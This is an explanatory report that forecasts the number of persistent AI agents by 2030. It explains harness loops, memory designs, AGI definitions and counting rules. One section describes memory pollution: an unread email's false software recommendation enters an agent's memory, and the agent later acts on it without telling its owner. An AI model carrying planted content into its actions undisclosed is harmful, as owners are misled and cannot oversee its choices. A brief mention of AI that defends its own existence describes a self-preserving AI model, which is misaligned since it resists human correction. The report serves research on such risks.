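# Forecasting the number of persistent AI agents on the web by 2030

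## What a persistent agent is

A persistent agent is an AI system that keeps its own memory between sessions and continues to act on the web without a new request each time. The best-known examples at the end of 2026 are personal assistants that watch an inbox, look for a cheaper internet contract or chase a refund while their owners do other things. Meta and OpenAI each released one in September 2026, months after an open-source program, OpenClaw, made the type popular with developers. Each is built around a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT. The model can't act or remember on its own, so the software around it supplies both abilities. How that software works determines what there is to count.

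### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text, in units called tokens that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. If the model produces the words "search for trains to Milan", a search happens only if another program reads those words and runs it. Engineers call that program the harness. An agent is a language model that a harness runs in a loop with tools, so that it chooses and takes actions towards a goal.

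Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, set out the loop for Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software:

1. The harness builds a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a description of every available tool, a note on what the agent may touch, and the user's request.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command".
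3. If the model has produced a tool call, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the loop repeats from step 2 until the model produces a message for the user.

Suppose someone wants the cheapest train from Paris to Milan on Friday. The model calls a search tool, and the harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's prompt. The model then picks a railway's site, calls the browser, finds that the page needs a date, fills one in, and reads the fares. Nobody wrote that sequence down beforehand. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1* distinguishes agents, which make the plan as well as execute it, from ordinary automation, which executes a fixed plan. The model can only request each action, though, and the harness can refuse it.

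Each pass through the loop makes the prompt longer. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once, including its own output. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, so an agent can fill the window without further input from the user. Resending earlier tokens also costs money. If each pass adds 1,000 tokens and the harness resends everything, the hundredth pass sends 100,000 tokens and brings the total to about five million. OpenAI avoids most of that expense by caching, which means reusing the computation for the unchanged part of the prompt. Bolin reports that the cost of running the model then grows in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than the square of its length. When the prompt passes a set length, the harness compacts it by replacing the full history with a shorter substitute, which can lose details.

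### Why a bare model forgets

A session is one continuous run of a model with one working context. The model seems to remember what happened ten minutes ago only because the harness has sent the record again. Codex's requests, for example, are stateless, meaning that each one carries everything the model needs and OpenAI's server does not rely on a stored copy of the conversation. The model's parameters, the billions of numbers set by training, do not change while it works. When the session ends and the harness drops the prompt, the next session starts with the same model and an empty context.

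This causes problems on long projects. The Decoder describes agents that try to do too much in one session and leave the work half finished, or that declare a task complete too early in a later session. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, addresses this with a handover file. In the first session, the agent writes down the state of the work. In each later session, it reads the file, does a little more, and updates it. The model learns nothing between sessions, so the continuity comes entirely from the file.

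### What persistence adds

Persistent agents extend the handover file to everything they do. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) describes how this works in OpenClaw and its many offshoots. Each agent has a folder of text files. One holds long-term knowledge, and others hold facts about the owner, a persona, the agent's name and the jobs it should do in the background. The harness copies these files into the prompt when a session starts. The agent can edit them with its ordinary tools, so a note it writes on Monday is in its prompt on Thursday.

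These files also give the agent an identity that outlasts any session. An owner can swap the underlying model for a newer one and still have the same assistant, with the same name, notes and unfinished tasks. Two people who use the same model have two agents. An agent can also end while its model keeps running. OpenAI calls each of its agents a dot, and resetting a dot deletes its conversations, saved memories and scheduled tasks, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. So it makes sense to count each separately kept set of memories as one agent.

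The last requirement is a way to start the agent when nobody has written to it. OpenClaw uses a timer, which its developers call the heartbeat. At set intervals, the harness sends the model a standing instruction to check its list of background jobs, and the loop runs as it would for any user request. Zhang and colleagues point out that the model processes this instruction as one more user message. An event, such as a new email, can also trigger the loop.

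Companies differ in how much they let an agent do without a fresh request, but they allow more reading than acting. When a dot looks for useful updates on its own, it can read the sources its owner has connected and save private notes, but it cannot send messages, change content in other apps or control a browser. The rules are looser for work the owner has assigned. Meta's agent, Muse, can continue such work after the owner closes the app, but it must check back before it sends an email or buys anything (Meta, *Introducing Muse*, 2026).

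### One agent, one day

This example day is invented, but the settings are sample values from OpenClaw's documentation. An owner in New York has an agent that wakes every 30 minutes, the usual default, between 9 a.m. and 10 p.m. It checks for urgent email each time it wakes, and every two hours it also looks for meetings that need preparation.

At 9:00 both jobs are due. The harness puts them in the prompt with the agent's notes, and the model calls the email tool and then the calendar tool. The calendar shows a client meeting at three with no agenda, so the owner gets a one-line alert. At 9:30 only the email job is due, and nothing is urgent. The model replies with a fixed phrase meaning "nothing to report". The harness recognises the phrase and throws it away, so the owner sees nothing, as happens for much of the day.

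At 11:00 the agent reads a shop's newsletter in the inbox and finds that the television its owner bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper (an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a December 2026 product announcement). The agent looks up the shop's price-match policy, drafts a refund request and asks the owner for permission to send it. The owner agrees over lunch. The agent then submits the request and writes in its memory file that a refund is pending.

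A persistent agent can carry mistakes from one session to the next, along with everything else it remembers. Another email arrives in the afternoon, apparently from a colleague, recommending a particular version of some software. The owner never opens it, but the agent reads it and makes a note. Some days later the owner asks the agent to install that software, and it picks the version in the email without mentioning the email. Zhang and colleagues open their paper with this case. In their experiments on a January 2026 version of OpenClaw, false information from the agent's background reading entered its memory and carried over into later sessions.

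The agent's last wake-up is at 21:30. From 22:00 until 09:00 the next morning, no model runs for it, and it exists only as files on a disk.

That makes 26 timed wake-ups. OpenClaw's developers estimate that a run uses roughly 100,000 tokens if it carries the full conversation history and 2,000 to 5,000 if it starts a fresh session. The day's monitoring thus takes about 2.6 million tokens with the full history and between 52,000 and 130,000 with fresh sessions, for much the same service. A wake-up run can last at most ten minutes unless the owner changes the limit, so the 26 runs would fill less than a fifth of the day even if every one hit the limit. The share of time an agent spends using a model is its duty cycle. "Always-on" describes the agent's schedule rather than constant use of a model, so a given stock of chips can serve far more agents than it can run at once.

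### A short history

The idea of a persistent agent predates the commercial products. In the spring of 2023, two open-source experiments, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, ran OpenAI's models in a loop, had them write their own task lists and saved intermediate results for later steps. They drew enormous attention but mostly did not work, because the models of the time lost track of the task or repeated themselves. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025, with its own virtual computer for browsing websites and running code, but it was still largely a service for single tasks. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Agent Can Create Your Spreadsheets and Presentations* (Crouse, 2025) reported that users selected an "agent mode" from a menu, and that subscribers to the expensive Pro plan had 400 agent messages a month while others had 40.

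OpenClaw changed the pattern in early 2026 by connecting memory, tools and the heartbeat to the messaging apps people already used. Within weeks, variants had appeared, and Moltbook, a social network for agents, claimed more than 1.5 million registered members. But the enthusiasm stayed mostly among programmers. In September, Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) still described such agents as a developers' tool that had yet to catch on widely. Meta launched Muse for the general public in the United States on 8 September, free for most uses. Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent* reported that Meta had modelled it on OpenClaw. OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, which OpenAI's *Introducing dots* described as "always-on agents built to handle everything". At first, Dots were available only to subscribers on the more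 expensive plans. By early December, OpenAI had extended them to its Plus plan worldwide and switched them on by default for large companies. Each user began with one dot, but Bonifacic (2026), in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, reported that OpenAI plans to let people run several. If that becomes normal, the number of agents could keep growing well after the number of users has levelled off.

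### Counting something that comes and goes

The relevant figure for 2030 is the stock of agents, meaning the number active on a given date, but early figures for new technology are nearly always cumulative. The Indian Express reported an estimate by Sensor Tower, a market research firm, that people downloaded Muse about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks. That total can only rise, and it includes people who opened the app once or never gave it a task. Moltbook's 1.5 million registrations have the same problem.

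The link between the two is churn, the share of agents that their owners abandon or delete in a given period. If N new agents appear each month and a share c of the existing ones drops out, the stock changes by

new stock = old stock × (1 − c) + N

and settles where losses equal arrivals, at N ÷ c. Take made-up numbers: ten million new agents a month and churn of 20 per cent. After four years people have created 480 million agents, and about 50 million are active. Halve the churn and the stock comes to almost 100 million with no change in the number created. A forecast that gets adoption right and churn wrong can easily be out by a factor of two or more.

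A measure based on activity can count agents that people no longer use. Phone apps mostly become inactive when their users lose interest, but an always-on agent may keep checking an inbox every half hour for someone who stopped reading its alerts months ago.

Nobody has four years of data on Muse or Dots, so a forecast has to start from a base rate, which is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases. For example, if six of twenty earlier products with an equally quick start were still growing after four years, 30 per cent would be a reasonable first guess at the chance that a new one will be too. Forecasters can then adjust that guess for what is particular to agents. The comparable cases are hard to choose because persistent agents resemble both phone apps, which people install in an afternoon and forget, and automated accounts on social networks, of which one person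 can run thousands. Using one history instead of the other would produce a very different forecast.

The count also depends on the definition. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT can already carry preferences and details from one chat to the next when a user has its memory feature on. ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*. If any assistant with web tools and a lasting memory counts, there may already be hundreds of millions of persistent agents. If the agent must also start work by itself, the count falls to Muse, Dots, OpenClaw and their rivals. It falls further if the agent must meet a stated standard of general competence, and further again if it must have no assigned task and pay its own running costs. The question is how many agents will be active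 under each definition at the end of 2030.

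## What would count as a persistent generally intelligent agent

The full phrase combines five conditions: lasting memory, lasting identity, action without a prompt, access to the open web, and general competence. An agent can meet each in a weak or a strong sense.

| Condition | Weak reading | Strong reading | Evidence for the strong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting memory | Some facts from one session reach a later one | The agent keeps learning facts and procedures from its own work | Teach it something new, wait several days, test it in a fresh session |
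| Lasting identity | The same notes and unfinished tasks survive a restart | Outsiders can tie the agent to what it did last month | Records of each action, with the reason for it |
| Action without a prompt | It wakes on a schedule its owner set | It finds its own work and carries it out | Logs of actions with no request behind them |
| Open web access | It searches and reads public pages | It logs in, fills in forms and pays on ordinary websites | Changes on other companies' sites that trace back to the agent |
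| General competence | It handles vague instructions across related tasks | It matches skilled adults at most mental work | A broad set of tests, run on the agent as people use it |

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works, gives the closest thing to a standard definition of persistence. A persistent agent has to keep its identity across restarts, maintain its own records beyond the session, and use those records when it acts later. An agent that runs once a day can meet these conditions, but even one that runs all day fails them if it wipes its records after each request. The survey calls every qualifying system "always-on", even if it does nothing until its user opens a session, so the term would include a chatbot that remembers its users. In ordinary speech, "always-on" suggests an agent that also starts work by itself, and this narrower sense is the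 one that separates Muse and Dots from ChatGPT.

They also want an agent with important records to be able to show what it knew, when it knew it and why it acted, which current systems often can't do. Counting only agents that meet the strong reading of identity would leave out many that people already use, so the weak reading is the practical one.

An agent may meet two strong readings, but never both at once. *Chatbots to always-on AI* (Shivam, 2026) describes agents called dots, each of which has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. This is web access in the strong sense. But a dot's unprompted research is read-only, so when it works on its own initiative it has web access only in the weak sense. It should still be counted, because it loads web pages and uses chips during that research.

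*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. With the same model and tools, a developer can build an agent whose user approves its actions or one whose user only watches. Better models therefore will not automatically make agents act unprompted, and the number that start work by themselves in 2030 will depend partly on what companies allow.

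### Testing for general intelligence

General competence is the hardest condition to define. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), an influential Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. The lowest grade, Emerging, means about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Competent means at least as good as the median skilled adult, Expert and Virtuoso correspond to the 90th and 99th percentiles, and Superhuman means better than everyone. The percentiles are among people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English essays are compared with those of adults who are fluent in English.

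A general system gets the grade it reaches on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The September 2023 version of ChatGPT wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but was Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so Morris and colleagues rated it "Emerging AGI". No system had reached "Competent AGI", the grade they thought closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

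Morris and colleagues did not say which tasks a system must be tested on, or how many it must pass. They mentioned a 90 per cent rule as an example but did not adopt it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that their scheme therefore has no single threshold. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, set out five levels of breadth. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, they objected that Morris and colleagues had only two, narrow and general. In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided general intelligence into ten mental faculties and proposed a procedure for testing them. The tests did not yet exist, and Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to build them.

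In their 2023 paper, Morris and colleagues put autonomous personal assistants at the top of a separate scale of autonomy, marked them "not yet unlocked", and expected them to need Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence. By 2026, Meta and OpenAI were offering personal assistants. These are less autonomous than the ones Morris and colleagues had in mind, since Muse still has to ask before it buys anything, but persistent agents evidently don't require general intelligence.

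*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a second test. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The test covers ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human intelligence, and each counts for 10 per cent of the score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for long-term memory storage.

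The storage tests take place in a new session, with external tools off. In one, the examiner teaches the system a made-up cipher and, after 48 hours' worth of other experience, asks for a message in it. In another, the user asks the system to use the Oxford comma and checks a week later whether it still does so without a reminder.

A dot or an OpenClaw agent might do both by consulting its notes. The two definitions differ mainly on whether notes should count. Hendrycks and colleagues treat long prompts and document retrieval as workarounds that hide a missing ability, and suggest that real storage might take the form of a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters. Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do, not how it does it. Their principle is better for counting agents, because the model acts on the web together with its harness and files, and an owner has no reason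 to care where the cipher was stored if the agent returns the right one.

Memory needs to be a separate requirement. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on memory storage would score 90 per cent, though Hendrycks and colleagues concede that it would have a form of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises averaging the scores because strength in one ability can conceal the complete absence of another. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them gives GPT-5 a zero. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent. People may reasonably disagree about that, but such a system is not a persistent agent.

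Forecasters need a definition that an umpire can apply. Metaculus' *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, a question on a public forecasting site, lists four feats for a single system:

- It passes a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try hard to expose it as a machine.
- Given suitable robot hardware, it assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari from instructions.
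- It averages at least 90 per cent on a broad set of exam questions.
- It reaches a set score on programming problems.

None of the four requires the system to remember anything the next day. In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected success in April 2033, and by July their median was November 2030. One peculiar item can also keep a list like this from being completed. *Metacalculus Bet Update* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that Wharton professor Ethan Mollick argued in February 2026 that only an old Atari game was left on Metaculus's easier question about "weakly general" AI. However, different models had met the other three conditions, and the question was still open in July.

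An agent might keep excellent notes and do most office work as well as the people now paid to do it, but be unable to guide a robot arm. It would be Competent on the 2023 scale. Hendrycks and colleagues would give it zero for storage with its notes turned off, and it would fail Metaculus's criteria because it could not build the model car. A system that could build the car and pass the exams, but forgot each day's work overnight, might meet Metaculus's criteria and do worse on the other two measures.

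Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* concluded that no model of early 2026 met the best-known definitions of AGI, including OpenAI's, which requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Todd reported that a 2025 update of *Levels of AGI* still rated the best models as Emerging. Todd also listed persistent weaknesses, such as handling projects of more than a couple of days and learning from more than about a week's experience. After GPT-6 Astra appeared, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared on 6 September that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of Hendrycks's co-authors, replied that Huang had given no evidence and no definition. The consultancy Forrester describes the exchange in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* and gives its own verdict in the title.

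A sensible bar for an agent on the web would combine criteria from both papers. With its memory and tools switched on, the agent should match the median skilled adult on at least 90 per cent of a broad set of non-physical tasks and pass the delayed memory tests. The 90 per cent threshold is a judgement, and 80 would also be defensible. Today's dots probably fall short. GPT-6 will have fixed some of the weaknesses Todd identified, but an agent fails if it is below the median on more than one task in ten, and people's work is very varied.

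The number of agents that qualify is unlikely to grow smoothly, wherever the threshold is set. An agent's competence comes mostly from its model, and every dot launched on the same model, GPT-6 Astra. If a later model meets the threshold and OpenAI moves all its dots to that model, the count could go from zero to millions within days.

### What the AI Agent Index includes

The most careful existing list of agents uses a much lower standard of generality. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, decided against proposing yet another definition and combined four properties from earlier work. An agent has to show all four:

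- Autonomy: it can do most of a task independently, though it may still need its user for critical decisions.
- Goal complexity: it can take a high-level request and reliably make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions.
- Environmental interaction: it can change things on a computer and choose its own tools, which excludes systems that only converse.
- Generality: it copes with underspecified instructions and adapts across related tasks.

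Staufer and colleagues then screened products for importance. A product counted as important if it had at least 10,000 web searches or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or if its developer was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to certain industry and safety initiatives. It also had to be public, usable without engineering skills and suitable for general purposes. They included Claude Code because people can do many kinds of work through code, but excluded GitHub Copilot, a narrower programming assistant. Of 95 candidates, 30 remained: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks.

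The Index counts 30 products as of 31 December 2025. Muse and Dots did not exist yet, and each would be a single entry however many people used it. The Index does not require an agent to remember anything between sessions or start work unasked, although memory is among the features it records. It excludes chatbots that only search the web, because searching changes nothing. A census of persistent agents can borrow the Index's idea of agency but needs a unit other than the product.

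### One memory, one agent

The unit to count could be a model, a session, a user account or a memory. Counting models gives far too low a number, because nearly all the products in the Index run on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so millions of separate assistants would count as only a handful.

Counting sessions, by contrast, overstates the number of agents. The example agent in New York woke 26 times a day, so if each wake-up were a new session, it would count as 780 agents in a 30-day month. Its owner could halve that number by having it check the inbox every hour. Session counts help estimate how many chips agents need, but they depend as much on how often agents wake as on how many agents there are.

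User accounts work better, and most estimates have to start with them because companies publish the figures. The number of accounts matches the number of agents only if each person has one agent, and OpenAI plans to let people run several dots. OpenClaw, which people can run on their own machines, has no central register of accounts.

The remaining option is to count memories, since memory is the part of an assistant that survives a change of model. This also fits Ding and colleagues' requirement that the same agent should be recoverable after an interruption. A memory is separate if it holds records that the harness supplies only to one agent's sessions. It doesn't matter where the records are stored, since a company may keep millions of people's memories in one database.

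This report therefore counts one agent for each separately kept memory, provided the agent has taken at least one action in the past 30 days. An action is a tool call that reaches beyond the agent's own memory, such as searching the web, checking an inbox or making a payment. The 30-day window matches the monthly figures that companies commonly report, but it will miss an agent that runs only once a year, such as one that renews car insurance.

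Suppose an owner copies an OpenClaw agent's folder. A copy kept on disk as a backup doesn't add to the count, because it takes no actions. If the owner starts it up, there are two agents, because their notes diverge from the first job onwards. A company that launched 10,000 copies would add 10,000 agents to the count, because all of them would be at work. They would drop out of the count once the company deleted them.

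Agents can also hand parts of a job to helper sessions, or sub-agents. A sub-agent that returns its result and disappears counts as part of its parent, much as a single tool call does, but one that keeps private notes and reads them on its next job counts as a separate agent.

Shared memory makes agents harder to count. If fifty sessions work from one common set of notes and keep none of their own, they count as one agent under the rule, even when all fifty run at once, because any of them could take over from any other without losing anything. If each session also keeps private notes, they count as fifty. A shop's AI assistant that remembers each customer separately counts once per customer, just as ChatGPT counts once per user. A big retailer could therefore add tens of millions of agents to the count by switching on customer memory, which is a good reason to trust the widest count least.

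Dormant accounts are easier to classify. An abandoned agent counts for as long as it keeps checking the inbox, but an unused download does not count. Estimates of how many people benefit from agents would have to subtract the abandoned ones.

An agent that keeps its memory when it moves to a new model is still one agent, but its competence may change. An upgrade can make it generally intelligent, and a later switch to a cheaper model can reverse that. If the owner exports the memory to a competitor's product and keeps the old agent running, the new agent is a copy and counts as a second agent.

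### The four counts

With the unit settled, the conditions give four counts:

- A memory-keeping assistant can use tools on the web and has a memory of its own that lasts between sessions. This is the widest count, and close to what Ding and colleagues mean by "always-on".
- An always-on agent is a memory-keeping assistant that also starts work by itself, on a schedule or when something happens.
- A persistent generally intelligent agent is an always-on agent that also clears the bar for general competence.
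- A self-supporting agent is an always-on agent that has no assigned task and must cover its own running costs.

Generally competent agents and self-supporting agents are both subsets of the always-on agents, but neither contains the other. A highly competent agent may have an owner who pays all its bills, and an agent with one profitable skill could support itself while failing most tests of competence. Hendrycks and colleagues set a higher bar than self-support for what they call "Self-Sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence. An agent that only earns enough to pay for its model does not need to defend its existence.

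| Case | Lasting memory of its own | Chooses and uses web tools | Starts work by itself | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with memory | Yes | Yes, if search is on | No | Memory-keeping assistant |
| A dot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Always-on agent; generally intelligent only if its model is good enough |
| A coding session | No, unless it draws on a lasting memory | Often | No | Not counted by itself; its lasting memory may be |
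| An OpenClaw agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the heartbeat | Always-on agent; competence depends on the model its owner picks |
| Scripted customer-service bot | At most a customer record | No, it follows a script | No | None |
| Web crawler | Yes, of pages it has visited | No, it follows fixed rules | Yes | None |

The chatbot is closer to being always-on than it looks. OpenAI has given ChatGPT a background process called dreaming, which goes through past conversations and updates the stored information about the user without a user request. A daily search scheduled by the user would make ChatGPT always-on, but dreaming doesn't because it only updates ChatGPT's own memory.

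Coding tools are also moving up the table. When a session of Codex or Claude Code ends, it leaves nothing that identifies itself as the same assistant. But a handover file that later sessions read and update is a lasting memory, and the rule counts that file once, however many sessions use it. Engadget's *OpenAI's latest Codex update builds the groundwork for its upcoming super app* described a preview in which Codex recalls earlier tasks and suggests things to do at the start of the day. If Codex began checking for things to suggest on a timer, it would be an always-on agent.

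Web crawlers, programs that follow links and record what they find, have run without prompts and kept enormous stores of data since the 1990s, so they are persistent by almost any standard. But they don't have a language model that chooses their next step towards a goal, so figures for automated web traffic, which include crawlers and simple scripts, can't be used as a count of agents.

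## How agents keep a memory, and how well it lasts

Counting one agent for each separately kept memory assumes that memories last. An assistant that has lost its owner's preferences and its own unfinished jobs is really a new assistant under the same name, even if the company's user figures don't reflect the change. Developers have five ways to keep old information available to a model. They can leave it all in the context window, replace it with a summary, let the agent keep notes, search stored records, or change the model's weights (its parameters). Most products use several of these at once.

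### Keeping the whole history in context

In the simplest design, the harness saves only a transcript of each session as it runs. It puts all the earlier transcripts in the prompt for the next session, and the model finds the relevant parts as it processes the text. Storage loses no information, and the order of events shows which of two conflicting facts is newer.

Whether an agent's history fits in its context window depends on what the agent does. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) uses test histories of ordinary chats with an assistant, in which 50 sessions come to about 122,000 tokens. At that rate, a session a day for a year would come to roughly 900,000 tokens. Browsing produces far more text. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) contains about 500 records of agents working on websites, which total 115 million tokens, or about 230,000 per run. Four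 of those runs would nearly fill a million-token window.

Replaying the full history is also expensive. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, gave agents short jobs in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance, some of which depended on a fact from an earlier session. In the easiest customer-support jobs, an agent without memory cost $0.00046 per job and one that replayed everything cost $0.00126, or 2.7 times as much. The chains of jobs were only four to six sessions long, and the multiple would grow with a longer history. Caching reduces the cost, but a long context also takes up scarce chip memory.

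A model can fail to combine facts even when they are all in its prompt. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, succeeded only 60 per cent of the time on customer-support jobs that needed several remembered facts at once, with the complete history in its prompt.

### Replacing old text with a summary

The compaction that keeps a single session within the model's context window can also serve as long-term memory. After each session, the model receives the old summary and the new conversation and writes a fresh summary, which the harness puts in the next prompt. This takes one extra model call per session, keeps later prompts short, and requires no search.

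But the model must choose what to keep before anyone knows the questions, and each rewrite may drop something. Zhu and colleagues traced one fact through 50 sessions. In session 4, a user mentioned being loyal to a skincare brand called VelvetEssence. The summary kept this fact for 30 sessions, but as the text grew, the line containing it moved from 40 per cent of the way through to 93 per cent. Then the summary exceeded its word limit, and the harness cut off the end, including the brand. By session 50, the only line left about skincare was about a niece who drinks a lot of water.

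Summaries work better for facts that change, because a model that rewrites the whole text tends to keep the latest value. When a fact changed during a job in Mishra and Mishra's tests, GPT-4.1 mini succeeded 70 to 100 per cent of the time with a summary, depending on the kind of work.

### Notes the agent edits itself

An agent can also keep a notebook and edit it one line at a time. It does this with its ordinary tools while it works, or the harness asks for an update when a session ends. In the version that Zhu and colleagues tested, the model receives the current notebook and the day's conversation and returns a list of notes to add, reword or delete. All other notes stay as they are, so a fact from the first week doesn't have to survive 50 rewrites. The harness puts the notebook in the prompt at the next session, and a longer notebook makes every later call cost more.

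How reliable an agent's notes are depends on the model that keeps them. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, recorded VelvetEssence as the user's preferred skincare "store". When asked a few sessions later which cosmetics brand the user liked, it named the neighbour's brand, because only that note contained the word "cosmetics". After session 24, it deleted 86 notes in a single update, leaving five.

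A stricter kind of notebook has a field for each fact, such as a customer's address, and a new value overwrites the old one. It was the cheapest memory in Mishra and Mishra's customer-support jobs, at $0.00066 per job. But if the software fails to extract a fact, that fact is never stored. On IT jobs that needed several facts, success fell from 100 to 40 per cent when a language model extracted the facts instead of hand-written rules.

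Agents can record procedures as well as facts, such as the steps that finally worked for getting a report from a hard-to-use website. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent may repeat a procedure it learned from one success in situations where the procedure no longer applies.

### Searching stored records

If the history is too long for the prompt and too detailed for a notebook, the harness can store all of it and retrieve a few passages when the agent needs them. The harness usually computes an embedding for each record as it arrives, which is a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then computes an embedding for the current question and returns the records with the closest embeddings, which takes very little compute.

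Similarity alone is a poor guide to what matters. In *Generative Agents* (2023), an influential early experiment, Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford University and Google populated a simulated town with 25 characters run by a language model. Each character kept a long list of observations, and the software ranked them by a sum:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by half a per cent for every hour since the character last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when it records the memory. Relevance is the similarity between the memory's embedding and that of the current situation. The software rescales each quantity to run from 0 to 1 across the memories, so all three carry equal weight.

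Suppose a personal assistant ranked its memories this way, and its owner asked it to book dinner with Anna on Friday. The memories below are invented. Each cell gives the raw value, then the rescaled one.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna suggested the Italian place on Mill Street | 48 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 4 → 0.43 | 0.70 → 1.00 | 2.19 |
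| Anna is allergic to shellfish | 400 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 8 → 1.00 | 0.60 → 0.80 | 1.80 |
| The owner had coffee at nine | 2 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 1.00 |

The memory of the restaurant ranks first and the memory of the shellfish allergy ranks second. If the harness retrieves both, the agent can check the menu for shellfish, but if it retrieves only the first, the agent books the table without knowing about the allergy. Retrieving a memory also resets its recency, so frequently used facts stay near the top of the ranking while a fact that matters twice a year moves down.

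MemGPT, also from 2023, let the model itself move information between working memory and storage. The design is modeled on operating systems, which keep the data in use in fast memory and everything else on disk. MemGPT's working memory is the context window, which contains the standing instructions, a block of key facts that the model can edit, and the latest messages. Its stored memory, outside the window, holds the full message history and any long documents. When the window is nearly full, the harness warns the model, which can save selected information before the oldest messages drop out. The model can later retrieve those messages with a search tool. Many current agents, including OpenClaw, divide their memory in much the same way.

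Embedding search handles changed facts poorly, because a customer's old address matches the question as closely as the new one. On Mishra and Mishra's changed-fact jobs, its success rate fell to between 35 and 70 per cent. The model caused some of the failures, as it received the correct value in 55 of those jobs but acted on it in only 30. The automatic check missed some cases where the model had reworded the value, so the true figure is probably a little higher.

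A passage can also lose its meaning when it is retrieved without its context. Zhu and colleagues asked several memory systems which bank a user's budgeting app works with. The correct answer was ZephyrBank, but a friend's app, mentioned weeks later, works with StarlingBank. The search returned "they integrate with a banking service known as ZephyrBank" and a near-identical sentence about StarlingBank, but not the lines identifying whose app was whose, and the model picked StarlingBank.

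Letting an agent search the records itself works better than using a standard retrieval system. Wu and colleagues wrote 451 questions about what an agent could have learned from its past runs on a set of websites. The strongest standard retrieval system answered 48.5 per cent correctly. OpenAI's Codex, which could freely open and search the same records as files, answered 69.3 per cent correctly, and a version with extra instructions and helper scripts reached 72.5 per cent. Codex took about three minutes per question, which is too slow for a chat but would be fine for a background run.

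### Changing the model's weights

The four designs so far leave the model as it was. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents improve with experience, puts them and learning in the weights into one formula:

(new weights, new records) = U(old weights, old records, experience)

U is the procedure that turns experience into a lasting change. In today's agents, it changes only the records the harness keeps, such as notes and skills. An agent that learned in its weights would instead run a short round of training after a session or a batch of sessions, making many small adjustments to the weights. The adjusted model would then respond differently without looking anything up.

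Training takes more computation than writing a note, and each agent would need its own version of the model. Researchers reduce the computation by leaving the main model unchanged and training a small set of additional parameters. New learning can also overwrite old learning, an effect now called catastrophic forgetting, which experiments in 1989 showed in neural networks that learned tasks one after another. Weights are also hard to inspect or correct. An owner can delete a line from a file, but removing one fact from a trained network without disturbing the rest is still an unsolved problem.

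*RPMem* (2026) gives some reason to try anyway, using a memory that carries what an agent has learned about a user from session to session in parameters instead of text. On five language models, this memory raised accuracy by 6 to 20 percentage points over the better of two alternatives, a prompt with no history and a prompt with the full history. Its advantage was largest when the gap between learning a preference and needing it was longest. But these tests were about users' preferences, which are among the easiest things to record as text.

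### OpenClaw's memory files

OpenClaw is the easiest current system to examine because it stores its memory in a folder of text files. Zhang and colleagues list the main files, and OpenClaw's documentation also lists the daily notes.

| File | What it holds | When the model sees it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Instructions on how to behave | Start of a session |
| SOUL.md | The persona | Start of a session |
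| IDENTITY.md | The agent's name and similar details | Start of a session |
| USER.md | The owner's preferences, relationships and current projects | Start of a session, within a small size limit |
| TOOLS.md | How the tools are set up | Start of a session |
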